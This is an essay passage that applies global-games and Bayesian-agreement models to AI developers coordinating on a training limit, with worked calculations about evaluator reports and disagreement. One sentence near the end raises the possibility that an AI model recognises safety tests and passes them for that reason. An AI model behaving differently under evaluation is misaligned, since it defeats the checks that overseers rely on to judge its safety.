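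When companies have only private signals and no earlier opinion about θ, a company can't tell whether its own error was high or low, so it doesn't know where it ranks among the others. Its rank belief is the probability it gives to another company being more favourable to acting than it is, and here that is one half. The limit then passes whenever θ is at least *c*. Since the required share *k* is 1 − θ, this is the earlier rule that people act when *c* + *k* is below 1.

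### Adding the public signal

Now an evaluator publishes a report that gives every company the same public signal *z*, which is θ plus an error with precision α. Each company also has its own private signal *x*, which is θ plus an independent error with precision β. All the errors are normally distributed. Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(1) is 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is 1.

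Suppose each company acts if its private signal is at or above a cutoff *x**. Two conditions determine this cutoff and the critical state θ*, the lowest θ at which the response succeeds.

The first is that at θ* just enough companies act. The share acting is the share whose private signals are above the cutoff, and the required share is 1 − θ*, so

Φ(√β(θ* − *x**)) = 1 − θ*.

Multiplying by √β turns the distance between θ* and *x** into a number of standard deviations.

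The second is that a company exactly at the cutoff is indifferent. It estimates θ by averaging its two signals, weighted by their precisions, and its estimate has precision α + β. Acting breaks even when the chance of success is *c*, so

Φ(√(α + β) × [(β*x** + α*z*)/(α + β) − θ*]) = *c*.

The first condition gives *x** = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β. Putting this into the second and rearranging leaves one equation for θ*:

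Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α/√β)θ* = √((α + β)/β)·Φ⁻¹(*c*) − (α/√β)*z*.

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, derive the same equation with the state variable defined in the opposite direction. The ratio α/√β measures how strongly the public signal pulls companies together relative to how strongly their private signals spread them out. If α is 0, the equation reduces to θ* = *c*, the answer for private signals alone.

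If *c* is 0.5, so that Φ⁻¹(*c*) is 0, and α and β are both 1, the equation becomes Φ⁻¹(θ*) = θ* − *z*. If the evaluator reports 0.5, θ* is 0.5, as it would have been without the report. If the evaluator reports 1, θ* falls to about 0.22, so the limit on training passes in many states where it would otherwise have failed.

The drop has two causes, and we can separate them using the model. Suppose the true θ is 0.3, so 70 per cent of the companies must act, and the evaluator reports 1.

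| What companies do with the report | Act if *x* is at least | Share acting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no report | 0.5 | 42% |
| Each updates its estimate of θ but expects the others to ignore the report | 0 | 62% |
| Each updates its estimate and expects the others to do so too | −0.57 | 81% |

The information in the report alone raises the share to 62 per cent, which isn't enough. The response succeeds only because each company also expects the others to react. A company at the cutoff in the last row has privately seen worrying news about the campaign's chances, but it thinks there is a 74 per cent chance that any given other company is more inclined to act than it is.

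Morris and Shin call this extra effect the publicity multiplier. If the evaluator reports 0.6 instead of 0.5, the information alone would lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4. When companies also allow for one another's reactions, the cutoff falls to 0.27, a drop 2.3 times as large. In a related game, Morris and Shin found that the multiplier is largest just before the public signal becomes precise enough to allow more than one outcome.

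### When the public signal allows either outcome

As θ* rises, the term Φ⁻¹(θ*) on the left side of the equation rises, while the other term falls at a rate of α/√β. The slope of Φ⁻¹(θ*) is smallest at θ* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. If α/√β is at most √(2π), the left side always rises with θ*, so the equation has exactly one solution for every *z*. If α/√β is larger, the equation has three solutions for some values of *z*.

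| Public precision α (β = 1, *c* = 0.5) | θ* if *z* = 0 | θ* if *z* = 0.5 | θ* if *z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 | below 0.01 |

A weak public signal influences the companies slightly and a moderate one influences them more, but a very precise one can make more than one outcome possible, depending on what the companies expect of one another. Suppose α is 4 and the evaluator reports 0.5. If the companies all expect one another to act, the response succeeds unless θ is below 0.03. If they expect one another to stay out, it fails unless θ is at least 0.97. When the true θ is 0.5, about 99 per cent act in the first case and about 1 per cent in the second. A third solution lies between these two, but it is fragile because a small change in the companies' expectations moves them away from it.

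A precise report still determines the outcome when the value it gives is far enough from the middle. With α at 4, there are three solutions only when *z* is between about 0.41 and 0.59. An evaluator who reports 0.7 gets a response in nearly every state where one is possible. A precise report of a middling value leaves the outcome unsettled, because everyone then knows that it depends on what everyone else does.

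Signals with these precisions are very rough, since a precision of 1 means a standard deviation of 1, which is as wide as the whole range of interest for θ, from 0 to 1. The next table considers more precise private signals and shows how precise the public signal can be while still guaranteeing a single outcome.

| Standard deviation of private error | Private precision β | Highest α with one outcome | Smallest standard deviation of public error |
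|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 50 | 0.14 |

If the precision of the public signal doubles, the precision of private information has to quadruple to keep the outcome unique. Better public evaluations therefore tend to bring back the two stable outcomes unless companies' own evidence improves much faster.

Companies with excellent private evidence can ignore the evaluator when they estimate θ, but not when they predict one another. Suppose the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the public error has one of about 0.07, so that β is 10,000 and α is 200. The ratio α/√β is 2, so there is still only one outcome. The public signal gets just 2 per cent of the weight in each company's estimate. If the true θ is 0.55 and there is no report, nearly everyone acts and the response succeeds. If the evaluator reports 0.45, a typical company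 lowers its estimate of θ only from 0.55 to 0.548, but the critical state rises to 0.67 and almost nobody acts.

A company at the new cutoff has a private signal well above the public one. It suspects that its own signal erred on the high side and that the others have slightly lower signals, so its rank belief falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The others reason the same way, and each company's caution gives the others reason to be a little more cautious. As a result, an announcement that hardly changes anyone's mind about the danger can stop a response that nearly everyone would otherwise have joined.

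### Public information that the actors create

So far the precision of the public signal has been fixed, regardless of people's private information. Angeletos and Werning object that in a crisis people learn a lot from watching prices and one another. If their private information improves, prices and behaviour become more informative too.

In their main example, people trade an asset before deciding whether to act, and the asset's payout depends on θ. The better their private information, the more strongly they trade on it, and the more the price reveals. When the model's other two parameters (traders' risk aversion and random variation in the asset's supply) are set to 1, a private error with a standard deviation of 1 gives the price an error of the same size. The ratio α/√β is then 1, and there is one outcome. Halving the private error reduces the price's error to 0.25, which raises the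 ratio to 8 and brings back multiple outcomes. With a fixed public signal, the same improvement in private information would have lowered the ratio to 0.5.

Angeletos and Werning get a similar result when people see a rough measure of how many others are acting. Their simplest example is a talk show on which a few randomly chosen people announce their private signals to everyone else. Three guests are enough to push the ratio above 2.51 if private precision is 1, and one is enough if it is 100. A developer that publishes its internal test results is much like a guest on that show. Publishing informs the other developers, but it may also make the outcome depend more on what they expect of one another.

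This is a serious objection to the usual case for global games, which is that a little realistic uncertainty removes the second outcome. The equation still holds, and Angeletos and Werning use it themselves. As private information improves, the second outcome survives if public precision rises faster than the square root of private precision, and they accept that whether this happens depends on details. If the asset's payout also depends on things unrelated to θ, the price's accuracy is limited, and good enough private information restores a single outcome. A share price is probably that kind of signal, because it also moves with interest rates and index funds' purchases. A prediction market on a specific danger threshold would be closer to their main example.

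Public information can also come from someone who opposes the response. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a central bank that can pay to make attacks on its currency more expensive. A very weak bank doesn't find this worthwhile and a very strong one doesn't need it, so speculators who see an intervention learn that the bank is somewhere in between. They can then treat the intervention as a reason to back off, or ignore it.

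Suppose attacking normally costs 0.5. If speculators ignore the bank's policy, they bring down any bank whose strength is below 0.5, and no bank gains by intervening. If they back off whenever a bank has spent 0.2 on its defence, only banks weaker than 0.2 fall. The bank can't choose between these outcomes, because its best policy depends on how the speculators will interpret it. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, and it persists even if each speculator sees the policy slightly differently. An AI company that spends heavily to defeat a proposed limit could have the same problem, because its spending makes the limit harder to support but also reveals that the company thinks it might pass.

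### Do people really receive signals like these?

Nobody at an AI company goes through dozens of rounds of reasoning about what rivals would do at imaginary test results, but Morris and Shin argue that people don't need to. In the game with only private signals, a person will behave exactly as the theory predicts if he estimates θ, treats every possible level of participation as equally likely, and then picks the better action. This shortcut doesn't work when there is also an informative public signal, because the public signal gives him some idea of how his private signal ranks among everyone's.

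The argument also needs some test results at which a developer would slow down alone and others at which it would never slow down. If everybody knew that θ was between 0.2 and 0.8, the first round would rule nothing out. This may be a mild assumption, since we can easily imagine evidence of danger so strong that a developer would stop regardless of its rivals. The assumption that test results fall on a continuous scale is harder to defend. If every private test gave only a pass or fail, the reasoning could not proceed step by step through intermediate results, and both outcomes could remain possible.

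The normal distribution matters less, since Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the currency result to a broader class of distributions. They found a single outcome even when speculators could see a sunspot, such as a public coin toss. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome also remains with any number of players and actions if each player's acting encourages the others and the errors become very small. In some of these games, however, the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. The theory is then much less useful for prediction, since nobody knows the exact distribution of developers' errors.

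The model treats developers' errors as independent, but developers that use the same tests may make the same mistakes. With no public signal, the reasoning about ranks still holds, because a shared error shifts everyone's result equally. However, they may all act on the same false alarm.

A more awkward assumption is that everyone knows how accurate the signals are, and knows that everyone else knows. Global games drop common knowledge of θ but keep it for α and β. Suppose again that α and β are really 1 and the evaluator reports 1. A company that expects the others to share its trust in the evaluator acts if its private signal is above −0.57. If it thinks the others believe α is only 0.1, it acts only if the signal is above −0.04, even though it trusts the evaluator just as much. Readers who argue about the methods behind an estimate, as they did about METR's, are partly arguing about α.

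Modellers can relax this assumption by giving people in the game different beliefs, which Anand and König list as one extension of the method. The modeller still has to specify what each person believes about the others' beliefs.

### A few large actors

Private errors average out in a large crowd, but not among two or three developers. Suppose that in the two-player slowdown game θ is 0.55 and the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each developer slows down if its result is above 0.5, which happens 69 per cent of the time. In a large crowd following the same rule, about 69 per cent would slow down. With two developers, both slow down 48 per cent of the time, and only one does 43 per cent of the time. Random errors can therefore stop a handful of companies from coordinating, even when the theory allows only one strategy.

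An actor's size also gives it influence over the others. *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) adds one large trader, like the financier George Soros, to a crowd of speculators with private signals. The table applies the paper's formulas to a response in which the large actor controls half the total weight, the cost of acting is 0.4 and everyone's information is very accurate. "Better informed" means that the large actor's errors are far smaller than the crowd's, and "worse informed" means that they are far larger.

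| The large actor | Response succeeds if θ is above |
|---|---|
| There is none | 0.40 |
| Worse informed, acts at the same time as the crowd | 0.33 |
| Better informed, acts at the same time as the crowd | 0.20 |
| Worse informed, and the crowd sees it act first | 0.20 |
| Worse informed, and the crowd sees it stay out | 0.70 |
| Better informed, and the crowd sees its choice first | 0 |

In the last case the crowd copies the large actor, so the large actor faces no coordination problem and acts whenever success is possible. Its size no longer matters, because the crowd follows it for its information. Size matters more when the crowd can't see what the large actor chooses. If the large actor controlled only 30 per cent of the weight, was worse informed than the others and acted at the same time as them, it would make no difference.

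This suggests that a leading developer could do more by visibly slowing down than an evaluator could by publishing another report, since the developer has influence and inside knowledge. But the large trader in the model profits only if the attack succeeds, so smaller traders have no reason to distrust its move. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large investor who wants the currency to survive has the opposite effect. A developer might want its rivals to slow down while it carries on, and they will look for signs of that. If a developer announces that it is delaying a training run, for example, its rivals may have no way to check the original schedule.

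## Does disagreement between evaluators matter if everyone weighs them the same way?

Suppose a second evaluator also publishes a report during the campaign for a binding limit on training. The first evaluator puts θ at −1, which suggests that the limit has no chance, and the second puts it at 2, which suggests that it would pass with hardly any support. Every company sees both reports, and they all agree on how accurate each evaluator is. In the standard model, the wide gap between the reports doesn't make it any harder for the companies to act together.

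### Why the gap drops out

Call the two reports *z*₁ and *z*₂, and suppose their errors are independent and normally distributed, with known precisions α₁ and α₂. A company with no earlier opinion about θ combines the reports into a weighted average,

*z* = (α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂) / (α₁ + α₂),

which has a precision of α₁ + α₂. If the evaluators are equally precise, readings of −1 and 2 average 0.5, and so do two readings of 0.5.

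To see why the company can forget the gap, take both precisions as 2. How well a value of θ fits the reports depends on the squared errors it implies, each multiplied by the evaluator's precision. For readings of −1 and 2, the total is

2(−1 − θ)² + 2(2 − θ)² = 4(θ − 0.5)² + 9.

For two readings of 0.5 it is 4(θ − 0.5)², without the 9. The 9 comes from the gap between the readings and is the same for every θ. A gap this large is unlikely, but it is equally unlikely whatever the true state is, so it doesn't help a company tell one state from another. The equation for the critical state θ* therefore still holds, with the average in place of the single report and α₁ + α₂ in place of its precision.

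In *On the Sources and Value of Information*, Myatt and Wallace (2008) use the same weighted average for any number of sources. They doubt that any information is perfectly public, because people may read the same announcement slightly differently. In their model, people want their actions to be close to both the truth and what others do, so they rely more on sources that everyone reads the same way.

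Suppose staying close to others counts for three quarters of the payoff. One evaluator publishes a clear number with an error variance of 1. The other has an error variance of 0.5, but its report is vague, and differences in how readers interpret it add another 0.5. Both reports are equally useful for estimating θ, but Myatt and Wallace's formula gives the clear one 71 per cent of the weight in people's actions. Disagreement then matters because the average action depends on which evaluator gives which report. If the clear evaluator reports 2 and the vague one reports −1, the average action is 1.14, and if they swap reports, it is −0.14.

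### Two evaluators can do what neither does alone

A second report can change how many outcomes are possible because the reports' precisions add up. The model guarantees a single outcome only if α/√β is at most about 2.51, where α is the combined precision of the public reports and β is the precision of private signals. If β is 1, the cost of acting is 0.5, and each evaluator has a precision of 2, the ratio is 2 with one evaluator and 4 with both, so the second report removes the guarantee.

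| Reports | Total public precision | Response succeeds if θ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from one evaluator | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 from one evaluator | 2 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 from both | 4 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 from both | 4 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 4 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 |
| −1 and 2 | 4 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 |

If a single evaluator reports 0.8, the companies respond in nearly every state where a response is possible. If a second evaluator then reports 0.2, success depends on what the companies expect of one another. The disagreement itself doesn't cause this, because the companies would be in the same position if both evaluators had reported 0.5. The second report matters because it is low and adds precision.

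The second source can be something other than an evaluator, such as an asset's price. In Angeletos and Werning's market model, adding another public source makes it more likely that several outcomes are possible. For example, if the price has a precision of 1, an evaluator with a precision of 2 raises the total to 3, which is enough to allow several outcomes.

More public information doesn't always have this effect. Readings of 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.7, which is far enough from the middle that only one outcome is possible even at a precision of 4. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) also finds that a more precise public signal can have this effect but can instead ensure a single outcome.

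### When evaluators make the same mistakes

These sums assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), two reports of precision α have a combined precision of 2α/(1 + ρ). This falls from 2α at ρ = 0 to α at ρ = 1, where the second report only repeats the first.

With α at 2, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the combined precision from 4 to 3.1. If the reports average 0.5, the critical state can then be 0.12, 0.5 or 0.88. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the combined precision to 2.5, and 0.5 is then the only possible critical state. Two evaluators who share most of their errors therefore give companies little more to coordinate on than one evaluator would.

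Adding evaluators helps less when their reports are positively correlated. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives the variance of the average of *n* reports as (σ²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], where σ² is the variance of each report and ρ is the correlation between any two. If ρ is 0.5, averaging ten evaluators reduces the variance about as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them does better than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low".

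AI evaluators can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Many use the same tests, and if the answers to a test were in a model's training data, everyone who uses that test will overrate the model. Outside evaluators also depend on developers for data, as METR did for its November estimate. If Anthropic's material exaggerated the company's recent progress, METR and Anthropic could both be wrong in the same way while appearing to confirm each other.

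Evaluators who use AI models to grade results may make the same errors even if they choose different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger for more capable models.

Consulting one another has a similar effect. In an example from Fernandes, three experts initially forecast 1, 5 and 3. The one who forecast 5 talks to each of the others, and each expert then reports the average of their own forecast and those they have heard. The reports become 3, 3 and 4, and their average rises from 3 to 3.33. The original forecast of 5 now counts for 44 per cent of the average instead of 33. If every evaluator reads METR's report before finishing its own, readers who average the results may count METR's findings several times.

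### What a gap reveals about accuracy

The gap between the evaluators did not affect the result because everyone knew how precise the evaluators were. Readers of AI evaluations seldom know this, and they may treat a disagreement as evidence about how precise the evaluators are.

Suppose the two evaluators are equally likely to be both accurate or both inaccurate. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 if they are accurate and 2 if they aren't, and nobody knows anything else about θ. The gap between their reports then has a standard deviation of 0.71 if they are accurate and 2.83 if they aren't. Accurate evaluators are four times as likely to agree exactly, so if the reports match exactly, there is an 80 per cent chance that the evaluators are accurate.

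A gap of 3 is more than four standard deviations for accurate evaluators but only about one for inaccurate ones. This gap reduces the chance that the evaluators are accurate to less than 0.1 per cent. Even a reader who was 99 per cent sure beforehand that they were accurate would now put the chance at only 8 per cent.

Each company in the game also has a private signal. If the public reports are far from that signal, the company has more reason to think them inaccurate. A company exactly at the cutoff calculates its chance of success twice, once for accurate evaluators, whose combined precision is 8, and once for inaccurate ones, whose combined precision is 0.5. It then averages the two results, weighting each by how likely it thinks that case is. With β at 1, the cost at 0.5 and reports that average 0.5, the results are as follows.

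| Reports | Gap | Chance of accuracy, from the reports alone | Response succeeds if θ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 0.04, 0.5 or 0.96 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 61% | 0.11, 0.5 or 0.89 |
| −0.25 and 1.25 | 1.5 | 33% | 0.5 |
| −1 and 2 | 3 | less than 0.1% | 0.5 |

Once the gap is wider than about 1.5, companies trust the reports too little to coordinate on them, and a single outcome returns.

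This inference already appears in some models of financial markets, where investors who don't know how accurate an announcement is trust it less when it is very surprising. The closest result about coordination is in *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019). Each investor in the model sees only his own return, which combines a shock that everyone shares with his own luck, and nobody knows how variable the shared shock is. An investor with a fairly good return suspects that he was lucky and that most others did worse. One with an extremely good return concludes that the shared shock was huge, so he has little idea where he ranks. After a large shock, only the risk-dominant action is reasonable.

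The investors in Morris and Yildiz's model are unsure how much the state varies, whereas the companies here are unsure how accurate the evaluators are. The probabilities in the table follow from Bayes' rule. The critical states are new, unpublished calculations that combine that inference with the regime change game.

### Does the disagreement help or hurt?

Disagreement weakens reassuring announcements as well as alarming ones. The next calculation uses the same assumptions and varies the average of the two reports.

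| Average of the reports | Critical state if they agree | Critical state if they are 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.5 or 0.96 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Without any report, the critical state would be 0.5. If the evaluators agree on a report of 1, the limit on training passes in almost any state where it could pass. Reports of −0.5 and 2.5 have the same average but much less effect. But if the reports average 0, disagreement makes it easier for the limit to pass, because companies are no longer sure that everyone else has been discouraged.

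When the average is 0.5, the effect of disagreement depends on what companies would otherwise have expected of one another. Suppose the true θ is 0.7. If the evaluators agree and each company expects the others to stay out, the response fails, because success would require a θ of at least 0.96. If the evaluators are 3 apart, the companies rely on their private evidence instead and the response succeeds. At a θ of 0.3, disagreement can stop a response that companies would have joined if they were confident that others would too. An advocate of the limit therefore can't assume that agreement among evaluators would help.

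How surprising a gap is also depends on how much error people expected. Toby Ord's lower figure for Anthropic's acceleration was within METR's wider range, so a reader who had taken METR's caution seriously had little reason to trust METR less. A reader who remembered only the headline figure of about two might have lost more trust.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the errors are independent. Suppose two inaccurate evaluators each have errors with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 15/16. The gap between their reports then has a standard deviation of 0.71, the same as for two independent evaluators whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5. No number of comparisons between their reports could distinguish the two pairs, but the combined precision is 8 for the accurate pair and about 0.26 for the correlated pair. Lu (2026) makes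 the general point in *Safe AI Evaluation* that different assessors may rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement alone doesn't establish that something is safe.

The analysis so far also assumed, for convenience, that the evaluators are equally good. If each instead has an independent 50 per cent chance of being accurate, and their reports differ by 3, there is a 63 per cent chance that exactly one of them is accurate. θ is then most likely to be near −1 or near 2, so the average of 0.5 is a poor summary. A company's private signal now affects which evaluator it believes. A company whose signal is 1 thinks the evaluator who reported 2 is nearly three times as likely as the other to be the accurate one, while a company whose signal is 0 favours the other evaluator by the same margin.

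These companies still have a common prior, and they would agree if they pooled their signals. All the calculations about accuracy depend on this. The companies may be unsure how reliable each evaluator is, but they must start with the same view of its reliability and know that they do. Otherwise, the gap between the evaluators' readings matters even when every company is certain how reliable the evaluators are. For example, if one company gives the first evaluator three quarters of the weight and another gives it one quarter, readings of −1 and 2 average −0.25 for the first company and 1.25 for the second. Two companies that use the same weights could also fail to act together if each believed that the other trusted the more relaxed evaluator.

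## Why might people who read the same evaluations still disagree?

Companies with a common prior can disagree about a model only because they have seen different evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that even this disagreement can't last once their opinions are common knowledge. If two people have the same prior, and the probability each now gives to an event is common knowledge, the two probabilities are equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen.

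The proof uses averages. Suppose it were common knowledge that developer A puts the chance of danger at 50 per cent and developer B puts it at 33 per cent. A would say 50 per cent in every possibility that their common knowledge leaves open, whatever its own test had found, so the average chance of danger across those possibilities must be 50 per cent. By the same reasoning for B, the average must also be 33 per cent. With a common prior there is only one average, so the two estimates can't both be common knowledge.

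### Reaching agreement by talking

Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely cases, which we can adapt to two developers, A and B. A model is dangerous in cases 1 and 4 and safe in cases 2 and 3. A's test distinguishes cases 1 and 2 from cases 3 and 4. B's test detects only case 4. The truth is case 1, so A puts the probability of danger at 50 per cent, and B, who has ruled out only case 4, puts it at 33 per cent.

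Each can work out the other's figure, because A knows B would say 33 per cent in both case 1 and case 2, and B knows A would say 50 per cent in every case. But B thinks the truth might be case 3, in which A wouldn't know whether B's figure was 33 or 100 per cent. The opinions are therefore not common knowledge when A and B start talking.

| Announcement | What it publicly rules out |
|---|---|
| A: 50 per cent | nothing |
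| B: 33 per cent | case 4 |
| A: still 50 per cent | case 3 |
| B: now 50 per cent | nothing more |

A learns nothing new from B's first announcement, since A had already ruled out case 4. But if the truth were case 3, the same announcement would have made A drop from 50 per cent to 0. So when A repeats its figure, B learns that the truth isn't case 3 and moves to 50 per cent.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people have a common prior and each has a finite number of possible pieces of evidence. They also showed that the two people can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing.

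The opinion they agree on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose a model is dangerous only if two tests give different results, each developer has run one of the tests, and each result is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Both developers agree that the probability of danger is 50 per cent, although sharing their results would tell them whether the model is dangerous. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare.

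### Do the premises hold for AI evaluations?

People seldom have common knowledge of one another's opinions about AI, because they seldom give probabilities for the same event. Anthropic and a critic may both call a risk "low" but mean different probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, which analyses arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Aumann's theorem applies only to beliefs about what is true, and only once people agree on what their terms mean.

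An exact probability may not show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people who think every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. She would have given the same answer after seeing a single head. Someone who hears only "two thirds" can't tell how many tosses she saw, so he may reasonably give more weight to his own. Readers of METR's November report had a similar problem, because Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. Aumann's two people would eventually agree by exchanging revised figures, but evaluators publish a few reports a year and then move on to the next model.

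People also can't be counted on to share their opinions honestly. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, but this holds only if the person states it sincerely. Developers have a reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to rivals, and a developer about to sell shares has a reason to play it down. Readers who suspect either motive will discount a developer's announcement, even when it is sincere.

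The common prior is the most controversial premise. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always had the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He didn't think this settled the question, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. For AI, there is also no record of past encounters with superhuman systems from which to form a starting view, so one reader may start from the history of other technologies and another from theoretical arguments about machines that pursue goals.

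### One warning, two readers

A reader's prior includes beliefs about evaluators as well as models. Suppose two readers both think a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. One trusts the evaluator and thinks it warns about 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. The other thinks it warns about safe and dangerous models equally often, perhaps because alarming reports attract donors.

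When the evaluator issues a warning, the trusting reader's probability of danger rises to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80 per cent. The doubtful reader's stays at 50 per cent, so that reader has no new reason to slow down. If the evaluator had given the all-clear, the trusting reader's probability would have fallen to 20 per cent and the doubtful reader's would have stayed at 50.

The two readers agreed about the model until the report came out. They could know everything about each other's reasoning and still disagree afterwards, because Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, which they lack. More warnings of the same kind widen their disagreement. If the trusting reader thinks the errors are independent, a second warning raises his estimate to 94 per cent and a third to 98, while the doubtful reader stays at 50.

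### Disagreement after endless evidence

If two readers know how often a test gives an alarming result for dangerous models and how often for safe ones, enough shared evidence will bring them to agree, however different their initial views. But *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that even a tiny doubt about those frequencies can prevent agreement.

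Here is their main example with numbers added. An optimist starts with a 33 per cent probability that a model is dangerous, and a pessimist starts with 67 per cent. They watch the same endless series of tests. The optimist expects about 75 per cent of the results to be alarming if the model is dangerous and about 25 per cent if it is safe. The pessimist expects about 77 and 23 per cent respectively. Each allows for these shares to be off by half a percentage point either way. Both also see a 1 per cent chance that the tests are worthless, in which case any share of alarming results is equally likely whether the model is dangerous or safe.

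| Long-run share of alarming results | Optimist's probability of danger | Pessimist's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 33% | over 99% |
| 75% | over 99% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | under 1% | 67% |
| 23% | 33% | under 1% |

If the share settles at 75 per cent, the optimist sees what he expected from a dangerous model and becomes almost certain that the model is one. The pessimist thought this share very unlikely in either case, so she concludes that the tests are worthless and goes back to 67 per cent. Whatever the share, they end up at least 33 points apart. Before the tests begin, each is 99 per cent sure of learning the truth and even surer that the other won't. Reducing the doubt below 1 per cent does not remove the problem.

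The result assumes that readers never rule out any long-run share of alarming results, whether the model is dangerous or safe. They must even allow that alarming results could be a sign of safety. In the usual models of learning, a reader who kept seeing 60 per cent alarming results would attribute any gap from the expected share to chance and become certain of danger. Acemoglu and colleagues find that less plausible than doubting the test. In their example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest a faulty instrument. Similarly, if an AI model passed every safety test perfectly, some readers might wonder whether it had recognised the tests.

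Acemoglu and colleagues proved that some small doubt of this kind can upset agreement in any of the usual models, but not that every small doubt does. Whether readers end up agreeing depends on how fast each reader's probabilities fall as the share moves away from what he expected. If the probabilities fall as fast as in a normal distribution, the readers agree in the end. If they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, some disagreement remains, though it may be slight. For one such distribution with an exponent of 2, and two readers who start at even odds, the paper's formula gives a final gap of 10 points if one reader expects a share of 70 per cent from a dangerous model and the other expects 90. The gap is only 0.15 points if they expect 75 and 77.

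The optimist and the pessimist can also agree for a long time before they disagree. After 100 tests with 75 alarming results, both would be more than 99 per cent sure of danger, because 100 tests are too few to distinguish a 75 per cent rate of alarming results from a 77 per cent rate. After 100,000 tests with the same share of alarming results, the pessimist would be back to 67 per cent sure. Few AI evaluations involve that many independent tests, so this is probably not the main reason people disagree about them now. It is more useful as evidence against the idea that people who have long seen the same data must come to share a prior.

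### When people can't see one another's starting views

In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) ask what happens when people have different priors but always say what they believe. Each person has a starting estimate of some quantity, such as how dangerous a model is, and sees one private signal. Everyone announces an estimate that combines the two, hears the others' estimates, then revises and announces again until nobody's estimate changes.

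Suppose each evaluator gives equal weight to its starting estimate and the signal it sees. An evaluator that announces 1.5 may have started at 1 and seen 2, or started at 2 and seen 1. If listeners know that it started at 1, they can work out that it saw 2. Two evaluators who know each other's starting estimates can use all the evidence, and their estimates end up a third as far apart as they began.

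If two people don't know each other's starting estimates, each has to guess how much of the other's announcement reflects evidence rather than a starting estimate. If the starting estimates are also independent, knowing their own doesn't help them guess. Each person's revised estimate then depends only on the two announcements and on what everyone already believed about the other person's starting estimate. Anyone who heard the announcements could calculate the revised estimates, so a second round adds no information and the exchange ends with some of the evidence still private.

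Hearing each other's opinions can even move people further apart in their views. In an example from Sethi and Yildiz, everyone expects A to start around 0 and B around 2, where we can take higher numbers to mean more danger. In fact both start at 1, both see a signal of 1, and both announce 1. Because A expected B to start higher, A infers that B saw something reassuring and goes down to 0.8. B expected A to start lower, so B infers that A saw something alarming and goes up to 1.2. Evaluators with reputations may affect each other in the same way. A mild warning from a group known for alarm could leave readers less worried than the same words from a group known for calm.

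When starting estimates are correlated, the second round reveals where each person started. Suppose both people's starting estimates average 0, with a correlation of 0.5, and both people first announce 1. If A started at 1, A expects that B started fairly high too, so A treats part of B's announcement as bias and revises to 1.11. If A started at 0, A takes B's announcement more seriously and revises to 1.22. B can tell from the revision where A started, and from that what evidence A saw. By the third round they have both used all the evidence, and the only disagreement left comes from their starting estimates.

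In theory any correlation is enough, but a weak one makes A's possible revisions hard to tell apart. With a correlation of 0.1, the two would be only 0.02 apart. Sethi and Yildiz regard full revelation after two rounds as an artefact of their assumptions, because people would have to announce exact estimates, know the correlations and draw very sophisticated inferences. AI evaluators' starting views are probably correlated, since many of them have read the same arguments, but nobody knows by how much. In practice, these evaluators may not do much better than people whose starting views are independent.

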